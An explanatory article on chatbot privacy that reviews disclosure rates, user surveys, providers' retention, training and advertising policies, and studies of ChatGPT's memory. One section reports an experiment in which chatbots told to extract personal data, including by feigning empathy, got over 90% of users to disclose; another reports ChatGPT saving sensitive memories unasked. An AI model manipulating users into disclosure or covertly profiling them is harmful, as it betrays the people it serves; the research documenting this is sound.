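The 8.1% is probably too low, and the researchers' own check suggests it could be much too low. Three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations and decided by majority which contained private data. The model had flagged 83 of these, and the experts agreed on 69. They also found private data in 31 of the 117 it had not flagged. If the model's error rates in these two groups held across the full collection, the true rate would be about 31%. The sample was not a simple random one, so that figure is only a rough indication.

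Publicly shared chats are also an unrepresentative sample. People often share a chat to show someone a useful answer, and would tend not to share one about an affair or an overdose, so Mollaeefar and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound for private chats. That is plausible, but sharing could raise the rate in some cases, for example if people often share CV drafts, which contain many names and addresses. WildChat, an earlier public collection, has a different bias. Its creators gathered a million ChatGPT conversations with users' consent by offering anonymous access, which attracted an unusual group of users and a disproportionate amount of toxic material.

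A more basic problem is that the 8.1% and Proton's 66% measure different things, which makes them hard to compare. Mollaeefar and colleagues mainly counted details that could identify or expose someone, and they left out religion, race, political opinion and sexual orientation because people tend to reveal these indirectly. They would count a user who pasted his home address into a complaint about a parcel, but not one who wrote at length about losing her faith and gave no such details.

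People seem more willing to discuss personal topics with chatbots than to share details that identify them. For *AI is from the devil*, a 2025 study, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues surveyed 422 people, including some who don't use chatbots, and asked the users how often they share various kinds of data when relevant. Users often shared information about their health, lifestyle, standard of living and opinions, but rarely personal identifiers or passwords. Someone who does this could answer yes to Proton's question without appearing in the PoPETs count. The provider could still identify many of these users from their account details.

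### The providers' own usage studies

Only the providers can sample ordinary private conversations. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI staff and academic economists, did so for OpenAI's consumer product in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). They used an automated system to sort a representative sample of messages by subject, so that no one had to read them. Non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all use, but most messages overall were for practical guidance, information-seeking or writing.

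Intimate subjects made up a small share of the messages studied. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the study's figures as 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% for games and role-play. The study's health category, which includes fitness, beauty and self-care, made up 5.7%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million.

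OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also classes 11% of use as "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. This category describes what the user wants from the chatbot, not the subject. "I feel awful today" would be expressing, whereas "Should I leave my husband?" would be asking, so the 11% includes harmless chatter and misses many of the most revealing questions. Sorting by main subject can hide personal content too, since a request to polish an email to an ex-wife about custody could easily be classed as writing.

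Anthropic found a similarly low share for Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid personal accounts in April 2025. Anthropic classed 2.9% as affective, meaning they were motivated by an emotional or psychological need, such as a wish for relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

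That definition leaves out much of what Proton counted. Anthropic excluded requests to produce content and, according to its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), requests for medical information. A question about what a positive chlamydia test means would not count toward the 2.9%. The appendix also gives an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, so a few very active people didn't produce the result. But a sample from less than two weeks can't show how many users have such a conversation in a year.

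Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a broader definition and got a higher figure. It started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them by unique user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of that group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. That is about 1.6% of the filtered conversations for health, 1.5% for careers and roughly 0.7% each for relationships and money.

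The 2026 study included practical questions about debt or medication that the 2025 study would have missed, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% is not evidence that people confide more than they did a year earlier. But the 2026 study left out requests for objective information, so it too undercounts sensitive topics as Proton defines them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in finding few intimate conversations, because critics accuse chatbots of encouraging emotional dependence, while Proton has an interest in finding many. Outsiders can't repeat the two companies' work because the logs are private. But the companies are competitors that got similar results using different categories, and both published definitions that show what they excluded.

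### From messages to people

Personal messages can make up only 2% of all messages even if 66% of people have sent one. If each message independently has a 2% chance of being personal, the chance that a user has sent at least one personal message after *n* messages is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 66% for 53 messages. The same arithmetic applies to the list of topics in Proton's survey.

By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's 6% applied independently to each conversation, a user would need only 18 conversations to have a 67% chance of seeking personal guidance at least once. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 25 messages a week in mid-2025, so 53 messages would take about two weeks.

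Real messages aren't independent, partly because they come in conversations. A woman who tells a chatbot that her husband has left will probably send several more messages about it in the same conversation. Suppose each conversation has five messages, and 2% of conversations are entirely personal. The share of personal messages is still 2%, but 53 messages make up only about 11 conversations, and the chance that at least one of them is personal falls to about 19%. Reaching 66% would take about 265 messages.

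People also differ in how often they send personal messages. If one user in five devotes 8% of messages to personal matters, the other four devote 0.5%, and all send the same number, the average is again 2%. After 53 messages, nearly all of the first group will have sent at least one personal message, but only 23% of the second group will have, which gives 38% overall. The overall share would reach 66% after about 170 messages.

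Differences in how much people use chatbots have a similar effect. The 2% is a share of messages, so it mostly reflects heavy users, who send most of them. Someone who opens ChatGPT twice a month may take years to reach 53 messages.

All three departures from independence mean that the simple formula overstates how quickly people reach their first personal message. They delay that message more than they prevent it. At 25 messages a week, someone would send 170 in about seven weeks and 265 in under three months, and many people in Proton's survey have probably used chatbots for much longer. Given the providers' figures, 66% is not surprisingly high. It is harder to explain why about a third of users said they had never raised a sensitive topic. Some will have forgotten or preferred not to say, and others use chatbots rarely. The remaining explanation is that personal use is concentrated in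 a minority.

The French answers about frequency support this. Among young AI users, 16% talk to AI about their personal life or ask it for advice at least once a day, 17% do so a few times a week, and 34% never do. If "several times a day" means twice, and "a few times" a week or a month means three, the daily group accounts for about 70% of these conversations.

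## Why people confide in companies they distrust

Two-thirds of the chatbot users in Proton's survey had raised a sensitive topic, but fewer than one in five trusted AI companies a great deal. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and what they disclose, and they had observed it on social networks before chatbots became popular. The legal scholar Daniel Solove considers the paradox a myth, because a decision to share one fact in one situation shows little about how much someone values privacy in general. A man who cares about privacy may still tell a pharmacist about his haemorrhoids. But Solove's objection does not explain why people would confide in a company they distrust.

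People may confide in a company they distrust because they think the help is worth the risk, or because they don't know what happens to their chats. They may feel they have no real choice because every useful service collects data. The chatbot's way of talking may also lead them to reveal more than they meant to.

These explanations predict different behaviour. People who have weighed the risk would keep confiding after learning how providers handle chats, whereas people who didn't know would become more careful. Those who feel trapped would ignore privacy settings they consider useless, but would switch to a free private service that was just as good. If a chatbot's design leads people to confide, similar people would reveal more to some chatbots than to others. The best test would randomly vary a chatbot's manner, warnings and privacy protections, and record what people typed. Existing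 studies have done parts of this, and many rely on self-reports.

### What 300 ChatGPT users would accept

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues at the University of Washington and Rutgers University surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. They found that 82% regarded chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% had discussed their finances, and 27% had used it for mental health support. At least 29% must therefore have discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT despite regarding chatbot conversations as sensitive.

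Confiding in a company one distrusts isn't necessarily a contradiction, since patients still talk to doctors even though medical records are sensitive too. The respondents' distrust was also fairly mild. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), ten points below neutral.

The survey included an experiment on how people judge different uses of their chats. Each respondent read 30 vignettes, short descriptions of an organisation obtaining their ChatGPT conversations. Each vignette combined randomly chosen versions of seven factors:

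- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- whether the recipient was in the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, such as advertising, training AI or fighting terrorism
- which conversations the recipient obtained
- whether the user had consented, had only been told, or did not know
- whether the conversations were anonymised
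- whether personally identifying information had been removed

Respondents rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, producing 9,000 judgements on each scale. Because the choices were random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor separately.

| Change in the vignette | Appropriateness (points) | Concern (points) |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
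| User told, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying information left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Big technology company, instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Personalised advertising, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

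Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying information had detectable effects, all small. With all three safeguards, the model's baseline vignette scored about 41 for appropriateness, which is below the midpoint, and removing them would lower that score by only about 7.5 points. Telling people about the collection worked almost as well as asking for their consent, so secrecy may have bothered them more than the lack of a choice.

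The result for advertising is surprising because advertising is central to Proton's warning. The margin of error runs from about −3 to +1.6 points, so a large effect on appropriateness is unlikely, though this doesn't prove that people are indifferent to the purpose. Respondents seem to have disliked almost any sharing of their chats, whoever received them.

Another part of the survey, unlike the vignettes, varied the benefit to the user. Respondents were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history for more personalised answers (63 out of 100), but not their search history (35) or email (17). When the benefit was instead a premium subscription worth $200 a month, the score for email rose only to 25. This fits the idea that people weigh what they give up against what they get, although the question was hypothetical.

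### What users know and do

People can only weigh risks they know about. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 US chatbot users, recruited through social media and personal contacts, for *From Awareness to Practice* (2026). On five-point scales, respondents averaged 2.4 for reading privacy policies, 2.3 for feeling well informed before using a chatbot, and 2.0 for confidence that chatbots handle their data securely and responsibly. About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation.

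The sample was younger and better educated than the US population, so its averages don't reliably describe users in general. But within the sample, people who used chatbots several times a day tended to perceive more risk than less frequent users, and were more likely to say they would adjust their settings. This suggests that ignorance of the risks doesn't fully explain why people confide in chatbots.

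Fewer people may act on such intentions. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reports a British survey of 211 users, in which 61 knew they could opt out of training on their chats and only 15 (7%) had done so. Lack of knowledge can explain why the other 150 hadn't opted out, but at least 46 people knew about the setting and didn't use it.

Many people who confide in chatbots may not mind if providers train on their chats. About three-quarters of respondents had heard that providers may do this, and about the same share were not at all or only slightly concerned about it, so there is little paradox to explain in the case of training. Respondents were more concerned about financial profiling. Only 20% had previously considered that a company might sell predictions based on their budgeting chats to credit agencies, but 59% were highly concerned once the researchers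 described this hypothetical case.

Some users also believe in protections that don't exist. In the British survey, 36% thought that opting out of training would remove what a model had already learned from their chats. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many users believed that laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected their chats. Those laws don't cover most chatbots. DuckDuckGo's survey found that most respondents didn't know that courts can demand chat records.

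Even people who understand the risks may not think about them while typing. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents in an imitation of ChatGPT, using material that contained names, addresses and other personal details. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send certain details, with options to remove or disguise them. The students then became more careful, sometimes editing out details by hand.

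That only weakly supports inattention as an explanation. The students were handling other people's details, and all of them saw the panel in the second session, so practice may account for some of the change. A participant in a study of a similar panel, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), said the panel had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots".

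### Resignation

Some people know the risks and have given up trying to avoid them. Malki and colleagues link this attitude, known as privacy cynicism, to distrust of providers and a lack of useful controls, and warn that others can mistake it for apathy. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, found the same attitude among Reddit users, one of whom wrote, "If I want the latest tech, I have to sell my soul/privacy."

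Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month, and 59 of them, or about 17%, wrote that no control could give them meaningful protection. The true share may be higher, since the researchers could count only people who volunteered this view. But the survey left out people who avoided using chatbots for support because of the same worry.

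These respondents cared a good deal about which controls a chatbot offered, which suggests that most of them thought something could protect them. Each respondent rated how four of nine controls would affect their willingness to use a chatbot. Controls for deleting conversations or whole accounts got the highest ratings. Compared with deleting a conversation, the odds of a higher willingness rating were 69% lower for an opt-out from training and 75% lower for processing chats on the user's own device, which many respondents didn't understand.

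The training opt-out also ranked lowest for perceived protection, partly because it alerted people to a use of their chats that they hadn't considered. In Proton's survey, 44% said a guarantee against training would make them more inclined to share, but the American results suggest that such a promise can also worry people by drawing their attention to the practice.

### How a chatbot's manner affects disclosure

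The clearest evidence on chatbot design comes from *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), a randomised experiment with 502 people. The researchers told participants only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and revealed its full purpose afterwards. Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. One set did not tell the chatbot to collect personal data. The other three told it to ask for data directly, to help the user before asking, or to build rapport by showing empathy and sharing relatable examples.

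The instructions had a very large effect. Going by the paper's test statistics, they account for about 43% of the variation in how participants ranked by amount disclosed, and the choice of model accounts for about 2%. More than 90% of people who talked to the data-seeking chatbots disclosed personal data, compared with only 24% of those given a voluntary form that promised a more personalised chat.

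Much of the difference from the ordinary chatbot is probably because it seldom asked for personal data. The three data-seeking versions asked for it about equally often, so comparing them is a better test of how the manner of asking affects disclosure. The friendly version obtained less data than the two blunter ones, but participants trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and seldom reported giving it false information. One participant said a direct version's questions were like an interrogation rather than normal conversation. Friendliness therefore made disclosure feel safer and answers more truthful.

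Participants who distrusted the blunter chatbots often answered them anyway, which looks like the privacy paradox on a small scale. But some protected themselves by lying. In a sample they checked, the researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, 33 of them to one of the two blunter versions. A survey that asks only whether people have raised a sensitive topic would miss these lies.

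The experiment shows how easily an operator could make a chatbot extract personal data, but it is not evidence that OpenAI or Google does this. Participants disclosed their age, hobbies and country far more often than their health or income.

An ordinary chatbot may encourage people to confide in it even if it isn't designed to collect data. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) argues that polite, validating replies lead users to see a chatbot as a non-judgemental confidant, which lowers their sense of risk. This can happen even when users know it isn't a person. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had perceived empathy in a chatbot. Almost all described that empathy as a programmed simulation, but participants said the chatbot's detailed understanding and useful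 advice had led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. They may have misjudged their own motives, and the researchers didn't interview anyone who found chatbots unsympathetic.

### When confiding is a reasonable trade

For many people, the realistic alternatives to a chatbot are telling a relative, waiting for an appointment or telling nobody. A chatbot is available at any hour, and using one doesn't risk gossip at work. Respondents to Kwesi and colleagues' survey valued being able to ask questions they couldn't ask another person, and some said that even an extra login step would be too much when they were anxious or depressed. Only 19% were receiving mental health care at the time, although the survey doesn't show how many of the rest had wanted care but couldn't get it.

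Distrust of the provider may also matter less to users than fear of people they know. Several of these respondents worried about a spouse, relative or friend reading their chats. Someone planning to leave a violent partner has good reason to fear the partner's access to her phone more than an unknown employee's access to a database.

Suppose someone values immediate advice at £50, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the conversation will later cost them £10,000. The expected loss is £10, so confiding is reasonable even if they distrust the company. At a chance of 1 in 100, the expected loss is £100 and confiding is no longer worth it. Distrust alone doesn't make disclosure irrational. Confiding becomes a mistake when people badly underestimate the risk, or when they give immediate relief too much weight compared with later harm, a tendency economists call hyperbolic discounting.

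Deleting a conversation might be a sign of such a mistake. Of the respondents whom Kwesi and colleagues asked about deletion, 46% had deleted emotionally sensitive chats. Some may have regretted what they wrote, but others may have planned from the start to get advice and then delete the chat.

Weighing the risk is also harder for years of conversations than for a single question. Remarks about a debt, an illness and a failing marriage can reveal much more together than separately. Users can't estimate the likelihood of harm well either, because it depends on how long the provider keeps their conversations and who else can obtain them.

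## What chatbot providers store, reuse and remember

The law professor Théodore Christakis compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. He summarised the comparison in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His main complaint is that users can't easily find out who may read or reuse what they type. He did not find widespread abuse.

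### Five boundaries

Christakis compares the providers on training, human review, advertising, and sharing with other companies or services. He calls memory an emerging fifth boundary because it cuts across the other four. A saved note about a user's illness can become training material, be read by a reviewer, or help determine which advertisements are shown.

He found that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. Anthropic was the last to start, in September 2025. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *New Study*, a shorter summary of the same research, more cautiously says "most providers". Users can opt out, but they may lose something by doing so, or the opt-out may cover less than they expect. Google ties the choice to a setting called Keep Activity. Turning it off generally stops Google from saving chats, so users can't return to old conversations. With at least two other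 providers, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation without warning.

A model could later reproduce what someone typed. On this risk, Christakis cites research from Stanford and Yale in which leading models, given the right prompts, reproduced thousands of words of their training data. Models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in the data, such as passages from famous books. A conversation that appears once is at less risk, though the risk isn't zero.

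All five providers also allow human reviewers to read consumer chats in some circumstances, for example to check quality, investigate abuse or answer a support request. Only Gemini displays a prominent warning not to enter anything the user wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The providers don't state in their policies how often reviewers read chats. If reviewers read one ChatGPT message in 100,000, they would read about 25,000 of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day, but any particular message would almost certainly go unread.

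Providers differ most on advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, while Anthropic was promoting Claude as ad-free. All five providers promise in some form not to sell users' data, but users can learn little from that promise about how many people could see their data. Providers still share it with contractors that supply cloud storage, analytics, human reviewers, safety tools and customer support. EU law allows these contractors to handle the data only as the provider instructs, and some of their work protects users. Gemini and Grok also exchange data with their owners' other services, often automatically.

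Christakis also asked the five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas typed into a chat would leak to other users. Each chatbot replied that the risk was very low or extremely low, but recommended precautions such as using a code name for a new concept. Christakis treats these replies as an admission by the products themselves. They are weak evidence compared with the written policies, because a language model produces such advice from what it learned in training and cannot inspect its provider's storage.

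### Policies for personal and business accounts

The table below covers personal accounts. The ChatGPT entries come mainly from two OpenAI help pages, *Memory in ChatGPT* and *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. Most of the Claude and Gemini entries come from Christakis's comparison. He gives some retention periods without naming the provider, but they match the terms that Google and Anthropic have published. The entries for Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot, which his comparison leaves out, describe the companies' terms in 2025, so they are the most likely to be out of date.

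| Chatbot | Terms as of | Trains on chats by default | Opt-out | Retention | Human review | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | October 2026 | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Possible | Draws on past chats and saved notes; users can turn it off |
| Claude | 2026 | Yes | Privacy setting | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training; deletion ends the longer period | Possible | Can draw on past chats |
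| Gemini | 2026 | Yes | Turn off Keep Activity | Up to three years for chats that reviewers have read, even after deletion | Possible, with a prominent warning | Can draw on past chats and other Google services |
| Meta AI | 2025 | Yes | No general switch in the US; an objection form in the EU | No single fixed period | Possible | Saves details from chats; users can delete them |
| Copilot | 2025 | Yes, in most countries | Privacy setting | 18 months, unless the user deletes the chat sooner | Possible | Saves details from chats; users can turn it off |

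King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, trained their models on users' chats by default.

The retention periods start at different points. A ChatGPT conversation normally stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, and the 30 days begin then. Deletion doesn't remove a copy that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. As the AOL searches showed, removing names doesn't always make data anonymous.

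If Claude users allow Anthropic to train on their conversations, it keeps them for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. It may keep the numerical scores from those systems, which contain none of the conversation, for seven years.

Business accounts usually have stricter terms, which is why Christakis left them out of his comparison. OpenAI doesn't train by default on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or ChatGPT for Healthcare. But a promise about training doesn't rule out other uses. OpenAI's contract for handling patient data under HIPAA doesn't cover the newest version of memory. The company turns that version off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers who enable it not to enter patients' health information. An employer may also be able to read chats in a work account, so someone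 who asks about depression there may have less privacy from their manager, even if the chat is less likely to be used for training.

### How ChatGPT remembers a fact

The model retains nothing, so memory is text stored separately, which the provider's software adds to the model's input when it seems relevant. OpenAI has built two versions of memory, and users can still switch between them where the option is available.

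The older version, called saved memories, dates from April 2024. Suppose the woman whose husband moved out in June asks ChatGPT for a cheap weekly menu and mentions that she now cooks for one. Besides replying, the model can write a short note, such as "User has recently separated and cooks for one", and send it to a tool called "bio", which adds it to a list attached to her account. When she asks for holiday ideas in March, the server adds the saved notes to the text the model receives with her question, and the reply may suggest trips for people travelling alone. The list is separate from her chat history, so the note remains if she deletes the menu conversation.

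OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, explains the newer version. A background process goes through many past conversations and writes an updated account of the user, who doesn't have to ask it to remember anything. OpenAI introduced an early form in April 2025 to supplement the saved notes, which tended to become outdated. After a trip, the June 2026 version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

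ChatGPT uses this material only when it is likely to help. Depending on the plan and region, the material can include uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Memory can also affect web searches. For example, ChatGPT may add a user's location or diet to a query about restaurants, so a detail that someone told only to ChatGPT could reach a search company.

### The study of 2,050 memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), by Dash, Wu and colleagues, examined ChatGPT's older saved-memories system and found that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without being asked. Werdmuller quoted this figure, which spread in October 2026 through news outlets such as Gizmodo, in Yildirim's *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (2026), and Futurism, in Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users* (2026).

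The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants used their right under the GDPR to get a copy of their chat histories, which they donated to the study. Most lived in Europe, about a third lived in the United States, and nearly three-quarters were men. The researchers found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the participants by searching for the bio tool's confirmation message.

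They then checked the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so they counted the other 96% of memories as saved by ChatGPT without being asked. This check would miss requests in unusual wording, but it would have to miss hundreds to change the conclusion. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used a similar method that also allowed for typing errors, and found almost the same share, 95%, in 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

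OpenAI's rules allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without a request, but the company's explanations were inconsistent. As late as June 2026, its help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* described saved memories as details the user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. A reader of that page would have had no reason to look for the 96% of memories that ChatGPT had saved without being asked.

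Dash and colleagues found that 28% of memories held personal data. They got this figure by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the GDPR's definitions and having it label each memory. Under the GDPR, any information about an identifiable person is personal data, so nearly every note in someone's account qualifies, even "User prefers short answers". But GPT-4o evidently applied a narrower test and picked out notes with details such as names or facts about a person's economic or social position. Its labels were also fairly rough. On a sample of 100 memories, they matched the researchers' labels 74% of the time on average, while the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

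Special-category data appeared in 7% of memories. Health information was the most common kind, and about 35% of participants had some in memory. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Assuming the labels are right, ChatGPT saved at least about 50 special-category memories without being asked, even if all 84 explicit requests were for such data.

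The remaining headline figure, 52%, is the share of memories that contain what the researchers call psychological information. They used seven categories from research on how people understand other minds: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. Some examples are intimate, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, while others are trivial, such as a note that a user compared their hair to a basket of bananas.

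Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological memories, or about 38% of all memories. Emotions appeared in only about 7% of all memories. The 52% of memories classed as psychological therefore mostly reflect what people wanted, though Futurism's headline about "detailed psychological profiles" fits some users' notes. Desires can still be revealing, since knowing that someone wants to leave a job or have a child may matter more than knowing their mood on a given day.

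GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as directly stated in or paraphrased from what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the low ratings are probably unfair, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that participants had uploaded.

A note can also mislead by presenting a temporary problem as a lasting trait. In an example from *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, with personal details altered, a question about symptoms became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The researchers' model rated 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memories as high or extreme risk, which doesn't support the paper's claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health details.

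The paper's claim that 41% of memories contain health disclosures is also doubtful. Most of these disclosures were facts such as age, sex or occupation. The same model rated 82% of all memories as posing no health privacy risk, a rating reserved for text without personal health data. By that measure, about 18% of memories contain health data.

Both studies describe a system that is no longer the default. Researchers could do them because the files users could download from OpenAI included each saved memory. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, those files no longer seem to contain the memories. Users of the newer version instead see a summary that OpenAI says may leave things out. This will make it harder for outside researchers to check what the newer system remembers.

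### AI Paper Trail

Proton's AI Paper Trail builds a profile from a user's conversations, without using the provider's memory. The user downloads their history from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Proton, where the model behind Lumo analyses the 200 most recent prompts. The report lists personal details and "red flags", scores the user's exposure out of 100, and estimates what their data is worth to advertisers.

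Pogorelec's report contained 47 data points and five red flags, with an exposure score of 58 and an advertising value of $185. Some of the prompts it treated as revealing had seemed harmless on their own. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool* (2026) received an estimated advertising value in four figures, though neither sum is a price an advertiser has paid.

The tool shows that a language model can build a profile from an ordinary chat history without human help. This supports Proton's argument about what a provider, a thief or anyone else with the log *could* learn. The inferences may still be wrong, and Pogorelec warns that researching a place or product doesn't mean it relates to the person asking.

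But Proton's model drew these conclusions after Proton had set it to look for them. The test shows that a provider could build such a profile, but not that any provider has. Evidence of that has to come from the provider's own systems, like the saved memories that Dash and colleagues studied. Those memories are real profiles, and OpenAI uses them to personalise replies. To test whether a company also uses such a profile to select advertisements, researchers could change what an account discusses and record whether its advertisements change.

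Using AI Paper Trail also means trusting Proton with a file that may contain years of conversations, although the tool analyses only 200 prompts. Proton says it deletes the file after the analysis and doesn't store it on Lumo's servers.

### Usefulness, control and deletion

OpenAI defends memory mainly by saying that it makes ChatGPT more useful. In one example from *Dreaming*, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash, and ChatGPT names a part that fits the photographer's camera and housing instead of giving the general checklist it gives without memory. Someone with a chronic illness could similarly benefit from not having to list their medicines each time. Abhisek Dash, the study's lead author, acknowledged to Gizmodo, in a remark Harrison Dupré quotes, that chatbots may need to know more about people to converse with them effectively.

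OpenAI judges its memory system by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. These are sensible tests of usefulness, but they don't measure whether the user wanted ChatGPT to remember the fact.

The company also answers that users have control, since they can correct the memory summary, delete saved notes or turn memory off. Some of these controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the original source in place. To clear ChatGPT of all information about her separation, the woman would have to delete the saved note, the chat in which she first mentioned it, and any other chat, file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted note for up to 30 more days for safety and debugging.

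If a user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, OpenAI starts a similar 30-day deletion of what ChatGPT has learned from them, but the chats remain. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may relearn the same facts from them. OpenAI also reserves the right to use some context in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off. While the training setting is on, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models, as it already stated in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

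Temporary chats give more protection because they don't create or update memories, and users can choose whether existing memories affect the replies. However, the conversation doesn't stay in the history. OpenAI now also offers locked chats, which Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) described before their release. ChatGPT doesn't use new messages in a locked chat to personalise ordinary chats. The lock helps against a partner who picks up the phone, but it doesn't erase anything ChatGPT remembered earlier.

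Users can also ask a question without saying it is about them. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on about 36 messages, nearly all the rewrites revealed less about the user, and the researchers judged that around nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. Rewording is likely to work less well when the advice depends on personal details, as when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together.

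### Sealed Mode

Christakis argues that existing protections depend too much on settings and promises that providers can change. He proposes a separate type of conversation, called Sealed Mode, for subjects that predictably lead people to reveal very sensitive information. He would start with health and wellbeing, and build in six protections by default:

- no training on sealed conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions that the provider defines in advance
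- a separate memory that never affects ordinary chats and that the user can view and delete
- no advertisements, and no use of the conversation to select advertisements elsewhere
- short retention, with rapid deletion
- no routine reading by staff, and a record of every exception
- strict limits on access, with logs that nobody can alter and regular independent checks

A sealed chat, unlike a temporary one, could retain a patient's list of medicines from one week to the next. It would also restrict the provider's own staff and systems, unlike a lock on the user's screen. Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as evidence that companies can already process requests on servers designed to keep their own employees out. A provider could declare its own compliance, seek certification or submit to a regulator, but he considers some independent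 check essential.

Sealed Mode wouldn't satisfy everyone, since 45% of Americans in a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites thought chatbot companies should never store health information. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests a simpler rule for all conversations, such as automatic deletion after three months. Automatic deletion would limit what a thief could steal, but it would remove the history that some people with long illnesses want to keep.

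The proposal also depends on sensitive conversations taking place in the sealed mode. If an ordinary chat drifts into a painful subject, the usual rules will already have applied to everything the user has typed. A mode for health would also leave out money, one of the main topics in Proton's survey. The woman could ask about her infection in the sealed mode, but the provider could still train on a separate chat about her missed mortgage payments.

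## Advertising based on chatbot conversations

Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram, but shows no ads in the conversations themselves. OpenAI puts ads below ChatGPT's answers and chooses them partly from the conversation. The table gives the main terms as of December 2026.

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 December 2025 | 9 February 2026 |
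| Countries | Most, but not the EU, the UK or South Korea | 89 |
| Signals | Typed and spoken chats, added to activity such as posts and likes | Current chat, general location and language; with personalisation on, also past chats, memory and reactions to ads |
| What advertisers receive | Reports on how their ads perform | Totals such as views, clicks and conversions |
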